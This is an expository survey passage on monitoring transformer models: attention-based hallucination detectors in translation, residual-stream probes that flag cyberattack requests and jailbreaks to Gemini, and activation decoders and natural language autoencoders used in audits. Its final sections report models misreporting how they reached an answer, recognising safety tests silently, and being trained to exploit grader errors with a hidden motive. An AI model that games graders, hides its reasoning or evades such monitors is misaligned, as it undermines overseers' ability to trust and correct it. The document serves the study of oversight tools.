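To measure saliency on the input, the team divided each recording's spectrogram, a chart of its energy by time and frequency, into patches. They blanked out random patches 20,000 times and recorded how much the probabilities for each output token changed. They also measured saliency on the encoder output, H, by setting random vectors in it to zero 20,000 times. The decoder receives the altered H directly, so mixing inside the encoder can't affect the comparison.

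They compared the attention weights a with the saliency scores s using the Pearson correlation:

r = Σ(aₖ − ā)(sₖ − s̄) / √(Σ(aₖ − ā)² · Σ(sₖ − s̄)²)

Here ā and s̄ are averages, and k runs over every pair of an output token and a moment in the recording. The correlation is 1 if plotting a against s gives a perfectly straight rising line, and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

Individual heads were unreliable. In the base model, their correlations with input saliency ranged from −0.02 to 0.52. Averaging the heads in each layer helped, and the correlation then rose from 0.11 in the first decoder layer to 0.59 in the sixth. In the large model, which has twelve decoder layers, the best layers were the eighth to the tenth. Averaging over all heads and layers was the best choice or close to it in nearly every case, and gave these correlations:

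| Task | Model | With input saliency | With encoder-output saliency |
|---|---|---|---|
| English transcription | Base | 0.577 | 0.752 |
| English transcription | Small | 0.633 | 0.706 |
| English transcription | Large | 0.621 | 0.718 |
| Italian transcription | Small | 0.539 | 0.594 |
| Italian transcription | Large | 0.544 | 0.573 |
| English to Italian | Small | 0.549 | 0.659 |
| English to Italian | Large | 0.551 | 0.683 |
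| Italian to English | Small | 0.485 | 0.519 |
| Italian to English | Large | 0.492 | 0.633 |

The paper may have swapped the large model's two encoder-output figures for Italian speech. Everywhere else in that column, the average is within 0.02 of the best single layer, and swapping 0.573 and 0.633 would make these two fit that pattern.

Papi and colleagues conclude that cross-attention captures about 50% of input relevance and, at best, 52–75% of encoder-output relevance. These percentages are correlations read as shares. Correlations are more usually squared, which gives the proportion of the variation in one quantity that a straight line can predict from the other. By that measure, cross-attention accounts for about 24–40% of the variation in input saliency and 27–57% in encoder-output saliency, which makes "half explanation" a generous summary.

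### What the encoder mixes and what the weights omit

For every model and task, cross-attention's correlation with encoder-output saliency is 0.03 to 0.18 higher than its correlation with input saliency. Papi and colleagues attribute this difference to context mixing. Mixing probably explains part of it, but the input comparison also required reducing each moment of the spectrogram to a single saliency score, because attention has no frequency dimension. In a preliminary test on the base model, taking the maximum over each region gave a correlation of 0.572 and taking the average gave 0.459. That gap of 0.113 is larger than most of the differences they attribute to mixing.

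Even when the encoder is excluded, the correlation between the weights and the saliency scores never exceeds 0.752. The saliency scores may be partly responsible, since a decoder that has lost most of H may behave unusually. But the weights also omit things that matter to the decoder. The study used raw weights, which aren't corrected for vector length. Its recordings were also long enough for different weights to have exactly the same effect, which Brunner and colleagues proved can happen in self-attention. In these models, this becomes possible at 65 encoder vectors, or 2.6 seconds of speech, and the English recordings averaged nearly ten seconds.

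A separate test suggests the weights are more useful than the correlations imply. The team blanked out the parts of the recordings that each method ranked most important and measured how quickly the base model's transcripts deteriorated. A higher score means the method better identified the parts the model relied on. Cross-attention scored 41.2, while input saliency scored 91.3 at full detail but only 52.9 when reduced to one number per moment. Most of the difference between cross-attention and full saliency therefore seems to come from cross-attention's lack of frequency information, which matters less for text.

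The explicit interface let the team study the encoder's mixing separately from the decoder's use of H. However, the saliency method is practical only for an audit, because computing the maps took about 27 hours for the base model and six to eight days for the large one. Generating the transcripts or translations and saving the attention weights took two and a half to six and a half minutes.

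## Detecting fabricated translations from cross-attention

A model produces its cross-attention weights while it translates, so a monitor can check them for every sentence. Researchers have used them to detect hallucinations, in which the translation is detached from the source. This is the clearest case of a monitor placed at the interface, and several groups have tested it on errors that people identified by hand.

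### Three kinds of hallucination

*Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* (Guerreiro, Voita and Martins, 2022) studied hallucinations in a small German-to-English Transformer. Some were *fully detached*, with no relation to the source. The model translated a sentence about opening the windows of a room and enjoying the view as "The staff were very friendly and helpful." *Strongly detached* hallucinations keep a little of the source. A complaint about the price of bus and subway tickets in Stockholm became a description of a hotel in the centre of Stockholm. *Oscillatory* hallucinations repeat words or phrases, as in "Aporia is the name of aporia, which is the name of aporia." A mistranslated name doesn't count as a hallucination, because the model was still translating the source, though incorrectly.

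Hallucinations are rare, so the researchers searched about 1.3 million translations with a range of detection methods. They took the 250 translations each method ranked most suspicious and a sample of the next most suspicious. Professional translators annotated the resulting 3,415 translations and judged 2,048 correct, 1,073 to have ordinary errors and 294 to be hallucinations. Of the hallucinations, 118 were fully detached, 90 strongly detached and 86 oscillatory.

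### Why the weights might reveal them

Cross-attention weights must sum to one even when the source sentence doesn't help the model predict the next word. Ferrando and Costa-jussà found that in such cases the weight often goes to the final punctuation mark or the end-of-sentence marker. Other researchers had already noticed the same pattern in hallucinations.

But the pattern is also common in good translations. When *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* tested an alarm based on the end marker's share of the attention, almost all the translations the alarm flagged were correct. Counting the source words that received very little attention over the whole translation worked much better, though the model had also assigned low probability to most of the hallucinations this method found. The paper recommends instead measuring the model's confidence by the average log-probability of the output tokens.

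### The optimal-transport detector

*Optimal Transport for Unsupervised Hallucination Detection in Neural Machine Translation* (Guerreiro, Colombo and colleagues, 2022) introduces a detector that measures how far a translation's attention is from that of good translations, instead of looking for one particular pattern.

It starts by averaging the weights over all heads in the last decoder layer, and then over all output tokens. Suppose the source is "The man sleeps" with an end marker, and the averaged heads give these weights:

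| Output token | The | man | sleeps | End marker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L' | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.0 | 0.1 |
| homme | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| dort | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The bottom row is the *source mass distribution*, π. The detector's first score is the distance between π and a uniform distribution, which gives each of the n source tokens the same weight:

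½ Σⱼ |πⱼ − 1/n|

The score is the share of the attention weight that would have to move to make the distribution even. Here it is ½(0.05 + 0.15 + 0.05 + 0.15) = 0.2. If the decoder had put 0.85 on the end marker and 0.05 on each word, the score would be ½(0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.6) = 0.6.

This score doesn't depend on where the weight is. The distribution (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4) also scores 0.2, although it favours the end marker. The second score takes position into account by using *optimal transport*, the mathematics of turning one distribution into another at the lowest cost. The cost is the amount of weight moved times the number of positions it moves. To turn (0.05, 0.05, 0.05, 0.85) into the good distribution in the table, 0.15 has to move three places, 0.35 two places and 0.25 one place:

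0.15 × 3 + 0.35 × 2 + 0.25 × 1 = 1.4

For (0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4), the cost is 0.7. The detector compares the new translation in this way with up to 1,000 good translations by the same model, all within 10% of its length. It then averages the four smallest costs, so a translation scores highly only if it resembles none of the good ones.

The final detector combines the two distances and needs no labelled hallucinations. If a translation's distance to uniform is higher than that of 99.9% of good translations, the detector uses that distance, rescaled to match the other distance. Otherwise, it uses the distance to good translations.

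### Results on the annotated translations

AUROC is the probability that a detector rates a random hallucination as more suspicious than a random non-hallucination, so guessing scores 50%. The other columns give the percentage of non-hallucinations that a detector flags when its threshold is set to catch 90% of hallucinations, first for all types together and then for each type separately.

| Detector | AUROC, % | False alarms, all types | Fully detached | Oscillatory | Strongly detached |
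|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ignored source words | 79.36 | 72.83 | 8.51 | 81.24 | 76.68 |
| Model's confidence | 83.40 | 59.02 | 4.62 | 72.99 | 65.39 |
| Distance to uniform | 80.37 | 72.22 | 3.27 | 78.78 | 88.32 |
| Distance to good translations | 84.20 | 48.15 | 36.60 | 40.04 | 63.96 |
| Combined detector | 87.17 | 47.56 | 3.56 | 41.38 | 64.55 |
| CometKiwi | 86.96 | 53.61 | 33.70 | 23.80 | 42.98 |
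| LaBSE | 91.72 | 26.91 | 0.52 | 50.26 | 28.88 |

The last two detectors are separate networks. CometKiwi predicts how people would rate a translation, and LaBSE compares the meanings of two sentences in different languages. LaBSE does best overall. It reads only the source and the translation, so it would work just as well on the output of a decoder-only model. The attention detector has the advantage of not requiring a second large network.

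Fully detached hallucinations are easy to catch by how far their attention is from uniform, and oscillatory ones by how far it is from the attention in good translations. But some of the success with oscillatory hallucinations probably comes from length matching. Guerreiro and colleagues explain that it penalises translations that are unusually long or short for their source, which helps with oscillation in particular. Without it, AUROC for the distance to good translations fell from 84.20% to 80.65%. A program could compare the lengths of the two texts without any access to the model.

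The combined detector misses translations that copy the German source, because the decoder attends to each word in turn while copying it and the attention weights look normal. Comparing the two texts would reveal the problem. The detector also misses mild repetition, such as "in design and design".

Tests on two other models gave similar results. The researchers counted a translation as a hallucination if at least two of three raters gave it the lowest possible score. Nearly all the Romanian-to-English hallucinations were fully detached, and the detector caught 90% of them with 0.46% false alarms. The Nepali-to-English ones were nearly all oscillatory, and the false-alarm rate was 48.52%. The model's confidence did much worse than guessing on these, with an AUROC of 26.38%, perhaps because repeated text is easy to predict. There were only 30 Nepali hallucinations, so the Nepali figures are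 rough.

### What the false-alarm rate means in practice

Suppose a service produces 100,000 translations and one in 1,000 is a hallucination. The combined detector would catch 90 of the 100 hallucinations. It would also flag 47.56% of the other 99,900 translations, or about 47,500, so only about one in 530 flagged translations would be a hallucination.

This calculation overstates the problem. Most of the benchmark's 3,121 other translations were included because at least one detection method flagged them, and ordinary translations should set off far fewer alarms. The selection may also inflate the 90% catch rate, since the benchmark leaves out any hallucination that every method missed.

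The researchers also tried a threshold based on ordinary text. They scored 100,000 translations from a cleaned dataset and set the threshold so that 1% of them would exceed it. With this threshold, the detector still caught most fully detached hallucinations, and nearly all the oscillatory ones it missed were mild. In the example, however, it would raise about 1,000 false alarms, so even if it caught all 100 hallucinations, only about one alarm in eleven would be real.

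Whether that is good enough depends on what an alarm triggers. *Looking for a Needle in a Haystack* took 200 translations with low model confidence, generated ten alternatives for each by randomly switching off parts of the network, and kept the one that a quality-estimation program rated highest. The share of correct translations rose from 33% to 85%, and the number of hallucinations fell by two thirds. Almost all the translations that were already correct stayed correct. In the example, generating ten alternatives for each of roughly 1,100 alarms would add about 11% more translating. That may be acceptable, but paying people to read 1,100 translations to find at most 100 hallucinations is harder to justify.

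### Measuring the source's contribution instead

ALTI+ can show how much a model relies on the source overall, which raw cross-attention weights cannot. *Detecting and Mitigating Hallucinations in Machine Translation* (Dale, Voita and colleagues, 2022) used it to flag translations with a low average contribution from the source.

On the same annotated translations, this worked well for fully detached hallucinations. With the threshold set to catch 90% of them, 67.4% of the alarms were correct, compared with 31.0% for the model's confidence and 70.3% for LaBSE. For hallucinations of all types, the figure was only 12.5%, slightly below the 13.9% for confidence. Dale and colleagues suggest that averaging over the whole output makes the method better at finding translations in which most tokens are fabricated. *HalOmi* (2023) reverses the method to detect omissions, measuring how much the translation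 used each source token.

Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Detecting Hallucinations in Neural Machine Translation via Model Introspection*, question whether a low source contribution is the right sign of hallucination. They made an English-to-Chinese model hallucinate by misspelling or capitalising words in the source, or by inserting a random one. They then traced each output token's dependence back through the network using layerwise relevance propagation (LRP). The source contributed slightly more to the hallucinations than to the original translations. In the hallucinations, however, a few source tokens, mostly near the beginning, supplied most of that contribution and continued to do so as decoding progressed. The end marker's share did not usefully distinguish the two, at 10.8% in hallucinations and 11.2% in the originals.

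The two studies used different measures, and Xu and colleagues provoked their hallucinations while Dale's team used natural ones, so it isn't clear which difference explains the conflict. But the patterns from the provoked hallucinations also helped to find natural ones. A classifier with fewer than 400 learned parameters reached an AUROC of 91.4% on German-to-English translations and 96.5% on English-to-Chinese ones. The same features computed from raw attention weights scored 70.1% and 68.6%, so much of the useful information is missing from the averaged weights. Recovering it takes a backward calculation through the network for each output token, which would remove most of the computational advantage of reading attention.

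They also ran a test in which hallucinations were rare. Among 10,000 translated news sentences, nine of the 20 that the LRP classifier rated most suspicious were hallucinations. They then set this classifier and LASER, a program that compares meanings across languages, to flag 1% of translations each. Nine translations were flagged by both, and eight of these were hallucinations. The test doesn't show how many hallucinations this combined check missed.

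### Fabricated words in speech transcripts

Speech recognition allows a simpler check, because a transcript follows the order of the recording. *NPUsper* (2026), which runs Whisper on phones, compares the cross-attention for each new token with that for the previous one. If attention has moved backwards in the recording, the software treats the token as fabricated and stops generating. The check needs no threshold, but it wouldn't work for translation, where word order often changes.

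There is also good evidence for monitoring Whisper's decoder itself. *From Text Metrics to Model Internals* (Jasiński, Barański and colleagues, 2026) compared detectors that examine the transcript, detectors that prompt a language model, and probes on the decoder's activations. The probes did best on real recordings with human annotations, and combining them with the text-based detectors did better still. The study didn't compare the probes with cross-attention detectors, but it shows that an encoder-decoder can be monitored without reading the interface.

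### The same signal in decoder-only models

Commercial translation services now also use large language models, which fabricate in subtler ways. *Fabricator or dynamic translator?* (Vasileva and Sim, 2026) describes a Dutch translation that changed "its nuclear and ballistic missile program" to North Korea's programme, although the source sentence never named the country. The paper's checker has no access to the translator's attention weights, so it uses a separate word-alignment program and flags any two consecutive words with no counterpart in the source. On 197 English-to-Italian translations, it caught 17 of 22 small additions and raised 59 false alarms. The optimal-transport detector would probably also struggle with such small additions, because two fabricated tokens in a 20-token translation make up only a tenth of the average it examines.

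Attention in decoder-only models can still help to detect larger fabrications. Chuang, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *Lookback Lens*, studied summaries and answers that contradict or go beyond a document in the prompt. For each attention head, they computed the average weight per token on the prompt, A(context), and on the text written so far, A(new). The *lookback ratio* is

A(context) / (A(context) + A(new))

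Suppose a head puts 0.8 of its attention weight on a 100-token prompt and 0.2 on ten new tokens. The average weights per token are 0.008 and 0.02, so the ratio, which is the prompt's share of their sum, is 0.008/0.028, or about 0.29. A linear classifier uses the ratios from all 1,024 heads in Llama-2-7B-Chat to predict whether a passage is fabricated.

In a decoder-only model, the source and the model's own text share a fixed total of attention, so a monitor can use the ratio to detect shifts between them. Ordinary cross-attention doesn't allow this because it covers only the source, but the merged attention in T5Gemma 2 would. However, the balance also shifts for harmless reasons. *Decoder-Only or Encoder-Decoder?* (2023) finds that the source receives less attention as the output grows. Averaging per token should reduce this problem, because a head that spreads its attention evenly has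 a ratio of 0.5 at any length.

When the researchers marked the passages to be judged, the classifier's AUROC was 91.2% on question answering and 85.3% on summaries, without retraining. A probe on the model's activations scored 91.4% and 83.6%. In real use, nobody marks where a fabricated passage begins, so they also tested fixed windows of eight tokens. The probe then did better than the classifier on question answering, where it had been trained (97.3% against 87.1%). The classifier did better on summaries (66.1% against 57.7%), but its score was still too low for a dependable alarm.

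Choosing between candidate passages is less demanding. When the classifier picked the best of eight candidates at each point, the share of accurate news summaries rose from 49.0% to 58.6%.

The useful signal was spread over many heads, and in some of them more attention to the prompt went with *more* fabrication. Chuang and colleagues suspect that these heads keep the text self-consistent. Averaging all the heads, as the translation detector does within its one layer, would partly cancel these opposite signals.

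Later detectors measure how concentrated attention is. *Detecting Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Internal Attention Divergence Signals* (van Dijk, 2026) uses each head's distance from uniform attention, much like the first score in the translation detector. Classifiers trained on these distances predicted whether answers were correct with an AUROC of 77% to 95%, depending on the model and the questions. *Attention Sinks as Internal Signals for Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (Binkowski, Adamczewski and Kajdanowicz, 2026) identifies tokens that receive a large share of the attention from later text. Its classifier relied mostly on those that also had large value vectors. This fits Ferrando and Costa-jussà's finding that, in translation, heavy attention to a token with a near-zero value vector adds almost nothing to the output.

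These classifiers learn from labelled examples, about 1,000 to 2,000 for Lookback Lens, and what they learn may not carry over to a different prompt or model. *AggTruth* (2025) considers Lookback Lens the best earlier method for checking text in windows as the model writes it, but warns that the method's ratio counts the whole prompt, including general instructions, and so may change when those instructions do. *LEMON* (Bar-Shalom, Geva and colleagues, 2026) compared the ratios for one fabricated token at matching heads in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B, and found a correlation of only 0.04. Lookback Lens had an average AUROC of 51.5%, barely better than guessing, when trained on five models and tested on a sixth. The paper's own detector, which treats the heads in a layer as interchangeable and also uses the probabilities of the output tokens, reached 69.4%. It added 6–8% to the time Llama-2-13B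 took to generate text, partly because obtaining the attention weights required a slower way of computing attention.

The translation detector avoids the problem of matching heads by averaging them. To use it on the Romanian and Nepali models, Guerreiro and colleagues only had to collect new reference distributions from each model, with no labelled hallucinations. The detector may need so little new data more because of the task than because of the interface. A good translation draws on nearly every part of its source, so a translation that neglects the source stands out, whereas a correct answer to a question may depend on one sentence of a long document. Separating the two explanations would require applying the same detector to an encoder-decoder and a decoder-only model doing the same translations, which none of these studies did.

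## Reading points inside decoder-only models

Decoder-only models also have places that all information about the prompt must cross. The boundary between two adjacent layers is one such place. Layer 16 and the layers above it, for example, receive only what layer 15 leaves in the residual stream, so the vectors at all positions after layer 15 together contain all the information about the prompt that the later layers receive.

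This holds only if the monitor keeps reading while the model answers. When the model writes "dort" in the earlier example, the first 15 layers are still retrieving information about "The man sleeps" and passing it to layer 16 at the new position. A monitor that stopped reading at the end of the prompt would miss this transfer.

A decoder-only model can also be cut between the prompt and the answer. Only the prompt's stored keys and values and the answer's first token cross this cut. *The Residual Stream Is All You Need* (2026) points out that each layer computes its keys and values from the residual stream, so they contain no information that the stream doesn't. But they take up more room. In Llama 3.1 8B, they come to 65,536 numbers per token, compared with 4,096 for the stream after one layer.

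So any decoder-only model has a reading point as complete as H and of similar width. Unlike H, it requires someone to choose the layer, and it grows as the model generates its answer, whereas H is finished before the first output token.

The numbers in the stream aren't labeled either. Every layer reads and writes through learned matrices, so in theory one could rotate all the vectors and adjust the matrices to compensate without changing the model's output. No single coordinate would then have a meaning of its own. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* reports that some coordinates do stand out in practice, and tentatively attributes this to Adam, the standard training algorithm. Even when a coordinate stands out for this reason, a monitor can't tell from that what it represents.

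### Probes that watch requests to Gemini

Google has put probes on the residual stream into its public Gemini service. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026) describes the research behind them, which aimed to detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The task is hard because harmless requests can look similar, such as a student's question about how attackers broke into the credit agency Equifax in 2017.

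The probes read the stream after one layer in the middle of the model. The simplest is linear and averages its score over the n tokens of the prompt:

score = (1/n) Σ w · xⱼ

Here xⱼ is the vector at position j and w is the learned direction. The model has already computed the vectors, so the probe adds very little work. Using another language model to judge the prompt takes over 10,000 times as much computation as the probe.

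Averaging fails on long prompts. A 100-token attack in 900,000 tokens of ordinary code contributes one part in 9,000 to the average. An *attention probe* learns how much weight to give each token, but when trained only on short prompts, it also failed on long ones. The team's preferred probe computes this weighted average within each ten-token window and takes the highest, so the surrounding text can't dilute the attack. The table gives error rates in per cent.

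| Classifier | False alarms, ordinary short prompts | Short attacks missed | Long-prompt attacks missed | Multi-turn attacks missed | Known jailbreaks missed | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 1.05 | 13.69 | 99.13 | 63.32 | 70.48 | 47.56 | 6.18 |
| Attention probe | 0.3 | 9.98 | 87.88 | 35.91 | 2.40 | 43.39 | 3.53 |
| Preferred probe | 0.7 | 8.58 | 3.03 | 26.25 | 2.41 | 42.46 | 2.64 |
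| Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge | 0.3 | 8.58 | 6.06 | 13.51 | 8.74 | 20.65 | 2.04 |

Jailbreaks are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. For the disguised attacks, Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrote each request as part of a story.

The attention probe missed 88% of attacks in long prompts, while the preferred probe missed only 3%. Both read the same kind of activations, so the activations contained the information needed to detect most of these attacks. But taking a maximum over a million tokens also gives harmless text many chances to trigger a false alarm, and one of the other designs flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Training an attention probe on long prompts also solved the problem, at 22 times the training cost.

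The weighted error makes the preferred probe look closer to Flash than it is, because it counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. That weighting is reasonable for a service where attacks are rare, but the probe missed about twice as many multi-turn and disguised attacks as Flash did. Kramár and colleagues write at one point that their best probe outperforms all the language models, but in their main results Flash and Pro both have lower weighted errors than any probe.

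When the probe classified the clear cases and passed the uncertain 8% to Flash, the weighted error was lower than with either method alone, although the error bars are wide. A combination of this kind needed about a fiftieth of the computation of sending everything to Flash. For this monitoring task, a decoder-only model already has a useful reading point that takes little computation to use. The main difficulty is that the probe has to work on prompts unlike its training data, and a probe on H would face the same problem.

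### Whether a probe adds anything to the model's own confidence

A probe is useful only if it detects something a monitor couldn't get from the output. Carmichael (2026), in *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, tested this for prediction errors in decoder-only models. For each token in a set of Wikipedia articles, he recorded the *loss*, which is high when the model gave the actual next token a low probability. The model's confidence already predicts much of the loss. Loss is usually higher when the model gives its top token a probability of 0.3 than when it gives it 0.95.

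Carmichael therefore fitted a regression that predicted the loss from two controls, the highest token probability and the length of the activation vector. He then trained a linear probe on the residual stream to tell whether the actual loss was above or below that prediction. To evaluate the probe, he ranked its outputs, the losses and the two controls, subtracted whatever the controls could predict from both the outputs and the losses, and correlated the remainders. He calls this correlation the model's *observability*.

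In the smallest GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, the probe's raw correlation with the loss was 0.514. With the controls it was 0.289, so the share removed was

1 − 0.289/0.514 = 43.8%

Across 14 models from six families, the controls removed 60.3% of the raw correlation on average, and between 43.8% and 75.8% in individual models. Most of what these probes seemed to find inside the model was therefore available from its output probabilities. A stricter control also subtracted what a small network could predict from the model's final layer. At GPT-2's best layer, this lowered the correlation from 0.288 to 0.140, so the middle of the model held some information that this network couldn't recover from the final layer.

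The 60.3% figure applies to probes that predict loss. It doesn't show that a probe for cyberattacks mostly measures the model's confidence, since a model can be equally confident in harmful and harmless answers. But anyone who builds a probe for wrong answers should compare it with the model's confidence before concluding that it detects hidden information.

The most striking results come from Pythia, a set of models that share their training text and most of their training procedure but differ in size and shape:

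| Model | Layers | Heads per layer | Observability | With final-layer control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| 1.4B, duplicate texts removed | 24 | 16 | 0.100 | −0.012 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
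| 12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

The three runs with 24 layers and 16 heads score about 0.10, and all the others score at least 0.208. Probing any other layer of the low-scoring models, or using a more powerful probe, did not raise their scores much.

Carmichael also followed the 1B and 1.4B models through training. Early on, both had an observability of about 0.3, which fell below 0.15 around step 16,000 of 143,000. It then recovered in the 1B model, but only briefly in the 1.4B model. The 1.4B model still ended up predicting text better, so a developer who watched only the loss wouldn't have noticed that its observability had dropped.

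The evidence that the shape of the model causes the collapse is weaker. The eight sizes form 28 possible pairs, so Carmichael's test gives a probability of 1 in 28, or 0.036, that the two lowest scores would belong to this particular pair by chance. But the 2.8B and 6.9B models also share a shape, so the probability that the two lowest scores would belong to any pair with matching shapes was 2 in 28, or about 7%. The third run helps show that the result is repeatable, but it is a near-copy of the second. No other Pythia model has 24 layers or 16 heads, so nobody can tell from this set whether the number of layers or the number of heads matters.

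Results from other families show that shape alone doesn't determine observability. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B both have 32 layers, 32 heads and vectors of 4,096 numbers, but Mistral's observability is 0.313 and Llama's is 0.093. Carmichael concludes that training determines which shapes lose the signal, a more modest claim than the one in his title.

"Architecture" in that title means the number and size of a decoder-only model's parts. The study includes no encoder-decoders, so it can't show whether an explicit interface makes a model easier to monitor. It does show that completeness doesn't guarantee that a probe can read a signal. The residual stream of Pythia 1.4B is as complete as that of Pythia 1B, but a probe can read this signal in only one of them. Training could equally make a signal in H unreadable. Carmichael's method also couldn't transfer to H unchanged, because H is the same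 for every token of the answer. To give each token its own score, the monitor would have to read the decoder.

The practical gain was small even where the signal remained. Carmichael counted a token as an error if its loss was above the median, and had the probe and a confidence monitor each flag 20% of tokens. On GPT-2, the errors that the probe caught and the confidence monitor missed made up 14.9% of all errors. Flagging tokens at random instead of using the probe would have given 13.0%. For other models on three question-answering tests, the share was mostly 10.9–13.4%. Carmichael didn't calculate the random rate for those tests, so the probes may have added little or nothing there.

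### Attaching a list of concepts

A probe answers one question that its designer chose in advance. To learn about things nobody thought to ask, an auditor needs a more general translation of the activations. The simplest method, mentioned earlier alongside DecoderLens, turns intermediate vectors into next-token predictions. Tong and Yu (2026), in *Bypass Observation*, propose making this a permanent part of the model and estimate the cost. For a vocabulary of V tokens and vectors of d numbers, the readout takes about V × d multiplications per layer. A layer of Llama 3 8B takes about 13d², so the added cost is

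V/(13d) = 128,256/(13 × 4,096) ≈ 2.41

Reading every layer would add 241% to the computation in the layers. Reading only some layers would add less, but a list of likely next tokens would still be a poor description of everything a vector contains.

Huang, Choi and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Concept Decoders*, built a bottleneck for the purpose at the research organisation Transluce. Their system takes the residual stream after a middle layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. For each token, an encoder scores 32,768 learned concepts and keeps the 16 with the highest scores:

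a′ = W_emb TopK(W_enc a + b)

The function TopK sets all the other scores to zero, and W_emb turns the remaining ones back into a vector. A second language model, the decoder, receives these vectors instead of the original activations, along with a question in plain English, such as whether the assistant is using a shortcut. The encoder doesn't receive the question, so its concepts have to be useful for many questions.

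The result is an encoder-decoder whose input is another model's activations. The decoder receives information about those activations only through the interface, which can carry much less information than the residual stream. Choosing 16 of 32,768 concepts takes about 196 bits, and encoding their strengths at 16 bits each takes at most 256 more, compared with 65,536 bits for the whole residual stream vector.

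Huang and colleagues trained the encoder and decoder on web text. The encoder read Llama's activations for 16 tokens, and the decoder had to predict the next 16. They then froze the encoder and trained the decoder to answer questions about what Llama had assumed about a user. A separate program described each concept based on the texts that activated it most. These descriptions are only partly legible. For example, when Llama assumed a user was male, the relevant concepts included the names "Jeff" and "Luis".

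The team tested the system on jailbreaks that had gotten Llama to give dangerous instructions. In one, a student dreams of a lesson on a topic such as building a bomb, and Llama has to fill in the teacher's steps. The decoder identified the dangerous request in 50% of cases, using only the activations on the prompt. No other method, including asking Llama what had happened, reached 30%. On a more complicated jailbreak, removing the bottleneck more than tripled the decoder's success rate.

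The bottleneck was also a disadvantage in a test where the team gave Llama a secret hint with the answer to a question about prime numbers. When asked afterwards whether it had used a shortcut, Llama tended to invent a clever calculation. Decoders that read its activations often revealed the hint, and the version without the bottleneck did best.

The bottleneck gives an auditor a way to check the decoder's answers. Llama's refusals of harmful requests usually cited the user's safety, but the decoder's answers cited legal liability about half the time. In 48 of 50 cases, one of the most active concepts had a description that mentioned legal contexts. That description also mentioned full stops and future events, so it may fit many prompts, and the match is weak evidence about why Llama refused.

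A more convincing example is Llama's frequent mistake of answering that 9.11 is greater than 9.9. The decoder mentioned times and dates about 30% of the time, and concepts related to dates were active in over 90% of cases. Earlier research had found that suppressing neurons related to dates corrects the mistake, which is direct evidence that those neurons contribute to it.

### Using ordinary text as the bottleneck

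Anthropic's *natural language autoencoders* replace the list of concepts with a few paragraphs of English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, start with two copies of the model they want to study. The *verbaliser* receives one activation vector h and writes an explanation z. The *reconstructor* reads only z and tries to rebuild the vector. Training minimises the squared distance

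‖h − AR(z)‖²

where AR is the reconstructor. The team reports the fraction of variance explained, which is 0 if the reconstructor always guesses the average vector and 1 if it is always exactly right. The finished systems reached 0.6–0.8, so the text left out 20–40% of the variation.

This objective does not require readable or truthful English, so the two copies could develop a private code. In some early runs, the text did become garbled while the reconstruction improved. The team therefore first trained both copies on summaries written by Claude Opus 4.5. To look for a private code, they paraphrased the finished explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstruction got only slightly worse, so most of the information seems to be in the ordinary meaning of the words.

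The explanations have helped with real audits. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The explanations mentioned Russian long before the answer began, even before the prompt gave any plausible clue. This led the team to faulty training examples, in which somebody had translated the prompt into English but left the response in its original language.

Anthropic also used the method to look for signs that Claude recognised a safety test without saying so. The team applied it to 50 random tokens from each response and counted the response if any of the 50 explanations referred to a test. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), responses met this criterion on 26% of problems in the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and in less than 1% of real conversations. When the team rewrote eleven evaluations with more realistic prompts,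 the rate fell or stayed the same on each. The percentages are better for comparing tests than for estimating how often Claude recognises one. On a test involving blackmail, for example, the method found fewer cases of recognition than Claude had stated openly, apparently because 50 tokens out of several thousand often missed the relevant passage.

In another experiment, an AI agent had to find the hidden motive of a Claude model that researchers had trained to exploit known errors in the system that grades its answers. With the verbaliser's explanations but no access to the training data, the agent succeeded in 12–15% of attempts, compared with less than 3% with other tools. But the verbaliser started as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had the same knowledge of those errors. It may have drawn on that knowledge instead of reading it from the activation, much as SONAR's decoder could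 fill in a missing word. The explanations can still give an auditor a lead, but they are poor evidence of what the activation contained.

The explanations also contain many false statements. One quoted "Wearing my white jacket", which appeared nowhere in the prompt. The rate of these fabrications didn't fall during training. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that general themes were more reliable than details, and that claims repeated across neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. An auditor can check a quotation against the prompt, but can't check a claim about the model's reasoning this way.

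The compute required also makes this a tool for audits. The verbaliser writes about 500 tokens for each activation it explains, and the team considers it impractical to explain every token of a transcript longer than about 10,000 tokens.

### When the model doesn't use the bottleneck

Both tools produce something much easier to read than H, but the observed model doesn't depend on what they produce. Unlike a decoder that has only H, the model continues from its original activations, so it can act on information that the concepts or the text left out. Tong and Yu compare such readouts to subtitles, because changing the subtitles doesn't change the film.

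Feeding an explanation back into the model shows whether it describes something the model uses. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 the first line of a rhyming couplet, which ended in "grab it". The explanation at the end of that line suggested that the model was planning to rhyme with "rabbit". They replaced the rabbit with a mouse in the explanation, converted both versions into vectors, and added the difference to the model's activation. When they added it strongly enough, the model stopped writing "rabbit" and mostly ended with "mouse" or "house". However, the method worked only about half the time and sometimes produced odd lines.

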